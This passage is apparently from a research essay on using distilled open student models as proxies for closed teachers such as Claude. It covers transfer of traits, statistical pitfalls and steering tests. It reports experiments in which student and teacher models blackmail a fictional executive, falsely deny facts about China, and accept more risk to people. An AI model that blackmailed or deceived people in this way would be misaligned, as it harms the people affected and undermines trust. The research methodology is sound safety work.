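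China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory's claims "groundless", and Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The ministry also described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies use themselves, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that independent researchers saw a lack of evidence for similar claims US officials made about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July.

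Anthropic's account is detailed enough that large-scale collection seems likely, although outsiders can't check the logs. But to use Kimi or a MiniMax model as a proxy for Claude, a researcher would also need to know which of Claude's replies the companies kept, how they used them and what else went into the training, none of which Anthropic's logs can show.

Text written by Claude can also teach a model a disposition that Claude doesn't have. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid such subjects. A model trained on that text would learn an evasiveness that came from DeepSeek's instructions.

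Anthropic also says it is developing safeguards that make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without worsening the service for legitimate customers. Michael Kratsios of the White House argued in an April memo, quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), that as such defences improve, companies relying on distillation should have little confidence in their models' reliability. Anyone using those models to learn about Claude would have the same reason to doubt them.

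### How much the copied data matters

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. Lambert thinks it matters much less. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to have a noticeable effect on its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, he estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, since one fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens. But he warns that a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse for no obvious reason.

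After Kimi K3 appeared, Lambert went further, arguing in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that copied data mostly helps early in post-training, when a model is moving into a new domain. Developers now do much more reinforcement learning afterwards, in which the model generates its own responses, so he expects distillation to keep "becoming less impactful". *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) agrees that distillation's effect is oversold, but grants that frontier data gives a model an efficient start in reasoning.

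Both sides have a stake in the answer. Anthropic cites the campaigns as a reason to restrict chip exports to China, and Lambert builds open models with data from other models. Lambert's estimates are rough, but he explains how he reached them. They make "critical core" look like an overstatement, at least for DeepSeek.

His argument is about performance, though, and a model may learn dispositions from far less data. OLMo began calling itself Claude after training on 1,000 everyday answers, and a Llama student learned Qwen's false denials from 20,000. If a developer fine-tuned a model only on 150,000 exchanges with Claude, the effect on its character could be large. In practice, the developer would mix them with other data, which could weaken the effect. When Draganov and colleagues planted attitudes in a teacher, the share of the data that came from the teacher mattered more than the number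 of examples. Later reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily erase what a model has learned, since the released Gemini models scored much like versions that had only had supervised fine-tuning.

### Whether copies lose their safeguards

Anthropic repeats developers' usual warning that the models in these campaigns are "unlikely to retain" the original safeguards. This is plausible for refusals, since the campaigns mostly targeted coding, reasoning and tool use. But a company can train its model to refuse by other means, so you can't tell from the released model's refusal rate what it learned from Claude.

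*InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tested whether models will help with information operations, found that Chinese-developed models complied less often than most Western ones. To find out why, the researchers also tried 50 factually grounded claims critical of China. Ten of the 19 models treated these much like any other political topic. The researchers concluded that political censorship accounted for part of the Chinese models' low compliance. The models are very unlikely to have learned this censorship from Claude, because Claude Opus 5 complied with the claims critical of China more often than with benign claims (83% against 70%).

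R1's students allow a partial test with a known teacher. DeepSeek had given R1 a round of reinforcement learning for safety. The students could learn from that training only through R1's text. The three Qwen students refused 7% to 26% of harmful requests, with the smallest refusing least. This fits Anthropic's warning, but nobody can say how much caution the students lost without the refusal rates of R1 and the original Qwen models on the same requests. The Qwen students also refused at least a quarter of the politically sensitive prompts, so a distilled model can still refuse some requests.

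A company can leave refusals out of its training data because they are easy to recognise, but dispositions that run through ordinary answers are much harder to remove. Tang and Yen's student models accepted more risk to people after training on correct science solutions that contained no refusals, and an open coding agent trained on Claude's bug fixes worked similarly to Claude. A model trained on millions of Claude's coding sessions might therefore behave like Claude on a coding job and still help with an attack that Claude would refuse. Such a model would be a bad proxy for Claude's refusals but possibly a decent one for how Claude behaves as a coding agent.

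### Why resemblance doesn't establish descent

If Kimi and Claude turned out to flatter users in the same way, Kimi might have learned it from Claude, but both could also have learned it from the same web pages, which now include a lot of text written by chatbots. Because of that text, a model's claim to be Claude is also weak evidence of who trained it.

Most developers can also train on the outputs of more than one teacher model. According to MeriTalk, the September advisory lists versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets of the six companies. A model trained only on Claude's outputs may still have learned from several versions of Claude. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

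The influence can also be indirect. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model. If Kimi K2.5 had picked up a habit from Claude, Inkling could have it too, even though Thinking Machines never used Claude's replies. Lambert notes that the best teacher is often a smaller model that nobody would have expected, so we can't assume that a developer trained on its strongest rival's outputs.

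Later training can make an open model resemble a closed one or hide an existing resemblance. Many developers reward models for the same things, such as replies that human raters like, so their models can come to behave similarly independently. Hugging Face also reports that most frontier labs now train separate expert models with reinforcement learning and then distil them into one. The released model then learns directly from the developer's own expert models, whatever data those models first learned from.

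A trait that two models share is only weak evidence that one trained on the other's outputs if the trait is also common among other models. If 80% of models trained on Claude's replies flattered users, and 50% of other models did too, then learning that Kimi flatters users would raise a 50% estimate that it trained on Claude's replies to only about 62%.

When a student model shares a trait with its teacher, an unusual trait is much better evidence than a common one that the student learned it from the teacher. R1's habit of leaving its reasoning empty before a stock refusal is so unusual that a Llama model is unlikely to have developed it independently. Flattery, caution and most other dispositions that researchers want to study in GPT and Claude are far more common, so a student could have picked them up elsewhere.

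## Testing a student before using it as a proxy

Researchers who train their own student avoid much of the guesswork that comes with released models, because they know the teacher, the starting model and the data. They still have to find out whether the student can stand in for the teacher on the trait they want to study. Four tests, roughly in order of difficulty, can help:

1. The student shows the trait.
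2. It shows more of the trait than a control student does.
3. The trait rises and falls under the same conditions in the student as in the teacher.
4. An intervention, such as steering or retraining, changes the trait in the same way in both.

Anyone with API access can run the first three, which need only the teacher's replies. The intervention test usually needs the teacher's weights.

### What an API lets a researcher check

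To test whether the student shows the trait, researchers should give the student and the teacher the same new prompts and have the same judge score both. Some of these prompts should set tasks that the training data didn't cover, because the student may show the trait only on familiar tasks. For example, a student trained on thousands of GPT's kind remarks about essays may praise every essay but still correct a user's arithmetic.

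If the control student's teacher also has the trait, both students will acquire it and the comparison will be uninformative, so researchers should measure the trait in that teacher first. A second control student, trained on human answers, shows how much the result depends on who wrote the answers. OLMo's rate of claiming to be GPT rose by 20 percentage points after it was trained on human answers.

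The control also matters when comparing conditions. Suppose a researcher measures how often three models praise a bad business plan, and gets these invented results:

| What the user adds | Teacher | Student | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 18% | 8% |
| "I'm an experienced investor" | 35% | 27% | 10% |
| "I've put my savings into this" | 60% | 45% | 20% |
| "Be brutally honest" | 5% | 30% | 4% |

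In the first three rows, the student's flattery rate rises with the teacher's. The control's rate rises too, perhaps because most assistants are gentler with users who have a lot at stake, so the match is weak evidence about this particular teacher. The request for honesty nearly stops the teacher's flattery but increases the student's. Anyone who used this student to study why the teacher flatters people who ask for honesty would be studying a behavior the teacher rarely shows.

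A real student may have failed this test. In Conmy's *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (2026), the source of the Nemotron blackmail result, the student blackmailed almost only when the AI's goal conflicted with the company's plans. Its teacher, Gemma, blackmailed in 100% and 93% of runs, apparently with and without the conflict respectively. However, the conflict could hardly have raised Gemma's rate, which was already near the maximum. Researchers should look for conditions in which the teacher's rate is moderate, so that it can rise or fall.

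Conmy also found that MiniMax-M3, an open Chinese model, was surprisingly honest about sensitive Chinese subjects in English but censored far more when he translated the questions into Mandarin. This difference would make a good test. A student trained on M3's replies in both languages should also censor far more in Mandarin. If it censored equally in both, it would not have learned M3's pattern of censorship.

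### How much of the trait passed on

The transfer shares below are calculated from published results; the researchers did not report them. For the *Imprinting* students, the share is the students' gap in harm avoidance divided by the teachers' gap.

| Trait and student | Teacher | Student | Baseline | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, Nemotron | 100% | 25.8% | 4.7%, untrained | 21.1 / 95.3 | 0.22 |
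| Denials about China, Llama-3.2-3B | 44% | 35% | 1%, untrained | 34 / 43 | 0.79 |
| Accepting harm, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.4-point gap | 27.7-point gap | none | 27.7 / 31.4 | 0.88 |
| Accepting harm, Granite-4.1-8B | 31.4-point gap | 23.5-point gap | none | 23.5 / 31.4 | 0.75 |

The shares for denials and blackmail both use the untrained model as the baseline, because nobody trained a control student for either trait, so they don't establish that denials pass on three or four times as readily as blackmail. If a Llama student of an honest teacher had denied 10% of the facts, the share for denials would be 25/34, or 0.74. At 25%, it would be 10/19, or 0.53. The comparison is also between different kinds of model, since Nemotron was a finished assistant and Llama was a base model.

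The two *Imprinting* shares instead measure the distance between two teachers that the experimenters had pushed apart. They don't show which teacher had more influence. With students of the original teacher as the control, Qwen2.5-7B has a share of about 0.7 for the harm-accepting teacher and 1.2 for the harm-avoiding one. Granite has about 0.8 for the harm-accepting teacher and 0.6 for the harm-avoiding one. Granite therefore seems to have inherited more of the recklessness and Qwen more of the caution, although these are single training runs.

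Measuring transfer from the wrong baseline can give a meaningless result. Before training, Granite's harm avoidance was within a point of the harm-accepting teacher's, so using the untrained model as the baseline would make its transfer share 4.0/0.8, or 5.

Konig and colleagues ran into a similar problem at their mildest steering strength. The steered Qwen teacher complied with 5 harmful requests out of 100 and the unsteered one with 4, while the student complied with 7 and its control with 6. Each pair differed by one request, so their ratio was 1.00, which would mean complete transfer. They call this estimate unreliable because the denominator is so small. Researchers should report the underlying rates with every share, and calculate a share only when the teacher and the control clearly differ.

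A transfer share above 1 can also be real. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, students blackmailed more often than the teachers whose answers they had trained on. The transfer share is a useful summary of how far a student moved, but it isn't the fraction of a trait that the student inherited.

### Why a second training run is worth more than another thousand rollouts

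Two students trained on the same data with the same settings can still differ, because a random seed determines details such as the order of the examples. Suppose a researcher trains $S$ students and collects $N$ independent rollouts from each. If the trait's rate is $p$ on average and varies between students with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the measured average is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{S}+\frac{p(1-p)}{SN}.$$

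More rollouts shrink only the second term, so the researcher has to train more students to shrink the first. Dang and colleagues trained three Llama students on plans from a deletion-prone teacher, and the students' results ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. Even with unlimited rollouts, the average of those three would have a standard error of about 15 points.

The Nemotron result is less precise than its 450 rollouts make it look. The rollouts came from three students, with rates between 21% and 31%. Treating these rates as three measurements gives a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, compared with about 4 points if all the rollouts were independent. Some of the spread between students could be sampling noise, since each produced only 150 rollouts, but three students are too few to tell.

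For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) spent weeks building better training data to teach models to reason in Greek. They then retrained one configuration with three seeds and got average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or training. They estimate that variation between runs was about twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually report.

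Their experiment measured accuracy, but dispositions also vary between runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared groups of five models that differed only in their training seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for how many runs a comparison needs. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ at the 5% level, each side needs about

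$$n=2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. If students vary by 5 points, detecting a 10-point difference takes about six students and six controls. At the $30 per training run that Conmy paid for his distress experiment, the twelve runs would cost $360. If students vary by 25 points, as Dang and colleagues' did, detecting a 20-point difference takes 33 of each. The formula is slightly optimistic for small numbers of runs, and researchers have to guess $\sigma$ before they start.

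Conmy's distress experiment is a good example to follow. He trained five students for most versions of the data and tested each student five times. He noticed that his seed had changed only the order of the examples, not the starting values of the LoRA parameters. When he varied both, the results were broadly similar.

### Four ways to get the wrong answer

A student may get the trait from its starting model. Qwen3.5-9B-Base censored answers about China. It also identified itself as Qwen more often than other base models did, which Conmy takes as a sign that some assistant conversations had leaked into its earlier training. So researchers shouldn't assume that a model labeled "Base" has no dispositions of its own.

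Researchers can measure the starting model directly, but a base model often answers too erratically for this to be informative. A better control is to train each of two starting models on the outputs of each of two teachers. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used this design in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* to study 32 cognitive biases, such as choosing differently when the same odds are worded differently. They fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds for every combination. Models that shared a starting model had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data.

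The grouping was weak, though. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none, grouping by starting model scored 0.10 and grouping by data scored 0.03. The datasets also weren't chosen to carry any particular teacher's character. Still, the result is a good reason to try at least two starting models. If Qwen and Llama both flatter more after training on GPT's answers than on Claude's, the difference probably comes from the answers. If Qwen flatters more than Llama with either teacher, much of the flattery comes from Qwen.

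A student may also be unable to act out the scenario. The clearest case is Conmy's 3-billion-parameter Llama student, which mostly couldn't play its part in the blackmail test. In the first version of that test, a judge flagged one of its responses as blackmail, but the student had written as Kyle, the executive, and threatened his mistress. Researchers should read the flagged transcripts themselves, particularly when there are only a few.

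One control is a harmless version of the same task. If a student can't find an email about a missed delivery and write to the right person, its results on the blackmail test don't show whether it would be willing to blackmail. Another control is to measure how often the student notices the opportunity, as Google DeepMind did. For example, a student that blackmails in 10% of runs and notices the opportunity in 20% blackmails half the times it notices. A teacher that blackmails in 60% of runs and notices in 95% does so 63% of the times it notices. Their overall rates are far apart, but they behave similarly once they notice the opportunity. This calculation is only as reliable as the reasoning text used to judge whether a model noticed, and closed providers hide their models' reasoning.

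Fine-tuning a capable model on another model's everyday answers can lower its scores on hard maths problems, even when the other model is stronger. The most likely explanation is that the student adopts a way of reasoning it has had no practice in. A little further training on the student's own earlier answers usually recovers most of the loss. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful in every case it examined.

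Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, describe students that confidently make things up or stop correcting their own mistakes. They blame this partly on a poor match between student and teacher. In one test, they had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model score solutions written by a 1.7-billion-parameter one. On hard knowledge questions, the larger model scored a wrong solution above a right one for 66% of the prompts they compared. A student that has stopped correcting itself may look stubborn or dishonest even if its teacher is neither.

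A control student should show similar damage, but not necessarily the same amount, because some teacher-student pairs match worse than others. Researchers should test both students on ordinary maths and instruction-following too, and be suspicious if one has lost much more ability than the other. If the starting model is a finished assistant, they can also train a control on that model's own answers, which keeps the fine-tuning but removes the teacher's style.

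The last confound is response length. If every sentence has a 1% chance of containing a complaint, a ten-sentence reply has a 10% chance of containing at least one and a forty-sentence reply has a 33% chance. A student that learns to write longer replies from its teacher will then look more distressed, even if its rate of complaints per sentence hasn't changed. Conmy's Llama student wrote about three times as much reasoning in the blackmail scenario as the untrained model, so length differences of this size occur in practice.

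The simplest control is to divide by length, as Conmy did for distress. But this overcorrects if each reply contains one complaint regardless of length, because the student that writes longer replies will look less distressed than it is. Kirouane and Petrocheilos rejected any behavioural measure that correlated with output length, which is too strict for a trait that makes replies longer, such as excessive apology. A better approach is to report the trait both per reply and per thousand words, and to trust a difference that appears in both.

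### The test that matters most

People train students so that they can examine activations and test the effects of retraining. To confirm that a finding holds for the teacher, they would have to steer or retrain the teacher, and if they could do that to GPT, they wouldn't need the student. OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning has allowed a crude version of the retraining check, but OpenAI is closing that service.

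A student that behaves like its teacher may still respond differently to further training. Tang and Yen's Qwen2.5-7B and Granite students had both inherited the harm-accepting teacher's trait, but the same preference training raised harm avoidance by 8.3 points in Qwen and by 37.5 points in Granite. A second version of the training, built from scenarios like those in the test, raised it by 7.9 and 27.0 points. A researcher using these students to predict how the teacher would respond to such training would get two very different predictions, at least one of which must be wrong.

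In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton and colleagues (2021) found that a student could match its teacher's accuracy yet often differ from it on individual predictions.

Liu and Sreedhar give a more direct example in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference. They wrote 470 questions designed to lure a model into one of 11 reasoning errors, such as ignoring how common something is. They found a direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations that tracked whether the model faced such a lure. On the three kinds of question where the models were most vulnerable, steering along this direction changed how often Llama made the intended error, from 31% of the time at one extreme to 69% at the other.

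They then tried the same procedure on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but was trained on R1's reasoning. They could still read the distinction from its activations, but steering at four layers moved its error rate by no more than 5 points, in no consistent direction. Someone who had found that steering controlled the error rate in one model would have been wrong to expect the same in the other, even though their overall error rates were similar (33.2% and 25.5%).

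These models are siblings rather than teacher and student, and the paper makes only a narrow claim. Liu and Sreedhar used a fixed steering strength, which may have been too weak for the distilled model. In one follow-up check, steering barely changed the model's predictions. A stronger or more flexible method might have worked. But a closed teacher and its student usually differ far more than these two models, so failures like this are probably common.

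A student's internals can also match its teacher's when its behaviour doesn't. Blank and colleagues found that students trained on a steered teacher's number lists always learned the steering vector, even for traits that never appeared in the students' answers. They could check this because each student started from the same weights as its teacher, so the two models' activations were directly comparable. Qwen's activations are not directly comparable with Claude's.

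Training can also leave traces in the student that are unrelated to the teacher. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking. They averaged the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model over the first five tokens of random web pages. This difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the pages were unrelated to it. For a model trained on number lists to love cats, the top word decoded from the difference was "cat". An AI agent with access to such results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

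Suppose a researcher trains a student on 5,000 of Claude's replies to people in distress and finds a strong "comforting" direction that is active even on unrelated text. Claude may have no such direction, because the student's could simply result from every training example being about comfort. Minder and colleagues suspect that such traces are a form of overfitting. They found that mixing in ordinary pre-training text mostly removed them, though it sometimes weakened the intended effect of the training too. For a proxy, it would also help to compare the student with a control trained on another model's answers to the same prompts, instead of with the starting model. Training on the same subject should affect both students, so any difference between them is more likely to come from the teacher.

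### Two partial answers

The best substitute for opening a closed teacher is to practise on open ones. Tan and colleagues did this in 2017, when they tried their method on risk scores with known contents before turning to COMPAS. For language models, a researcher could treat Gemma as if it were closed:

1. Train a Qwen student on Gemma's text alone.
2. Find the activations that seem to drive the student's distress, and a retraining method that reduces it.
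3. Write down what each intervention should do to Gemma, including how large the effect should be.
4. Open Gemma's weights and check.

The predictions must be about effects, because a direction in Qwen can't be copied into Gemma. A suitable prediction would be that removing the direction that the same procedure finds in Gemma at least halves its distress score without changing its maths score.

After testing enough pairs, the researcher would know how often such predictions hold. Ten pairs would be a start, but if seven predictions held, the true success rate could still be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The rate might also be lower for closed teachers, which are larger than most open ones and may have had more reinforcement learning. None of the open-model experiments described so far followed this procedure through to the teacher. R1 and its students would be an obvious place to begin.

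The other partial answer is to have the developer run the check. The closest existing example is the roleplay result, which Google DeepMind found in Gemini and Conmy later largely reproduced in Nemotron. Replacing the answers to roleplay prompts had similar effects in a model built on a closed base and in an open student from another company.

This is encouraging, but it falls short of the intervention test. Google published first, so Conmy already knew which prompts to try. The Gemini model in the experiment was itself a student, and Nemotron had a different teacher. After the replacement, Nemotron still blackmailed about four times as often as the model that wrote the new answers, so the agreement was incomplete. The experiment concerned training data, so it doesn't show whether the two models' activations are alike.

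A developer check would be more convincing if the outsider published the prediction beforehand and the developer agreed to release the result either way. Otherwise, the developer could publish only the checks that reflect well on its model. The check could be as small as adding a steering vector or fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, which is routine for a company that has the weights. The company could report the outcome without releasing the weights.

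### What each question requires

The amount of evidence needed from a student depends on what the researcher wants to claim. The table gives the minimum for questions about a closed teacher. "Several runs" means at least three students and three controls, and more if they vary widely.

| Question | Least evidence needed from a student |
|---|---|
| Does the teacher have the trait? | None. Ask the teacher. |
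| Do the teacher's replies pass the trait on? | The student exceeds a matched control over several runs, with the starting model, capability, training damage and length checked. |
| Which replies pass it on? | Replacing those replies changes the trait, and replacing as many random ones doesn't, over several runs. |
| What sets the trait off in the teacher? | The student only supplies guesses. Each one needs checking on the teacher with new prompts. |
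| Would a certain kind of retraining remove the trait from the teacher? | The retraining works in students with at least two different starting models, and similar predictions have held for open teachers. A firm claim needs a developer check. |
| Which activations drive the trait in the teacher? | Steering changes the trait in the student but not through a trace of narrow training, and the same procedure has worked in open teachers. Without a developer check, the answer remains a hypothesis. |
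| Is the teacher free of a rare or hidden behaviour? | No result from a student is enough. If the student misbehaves, that is a lead to follow up in the teacher. |
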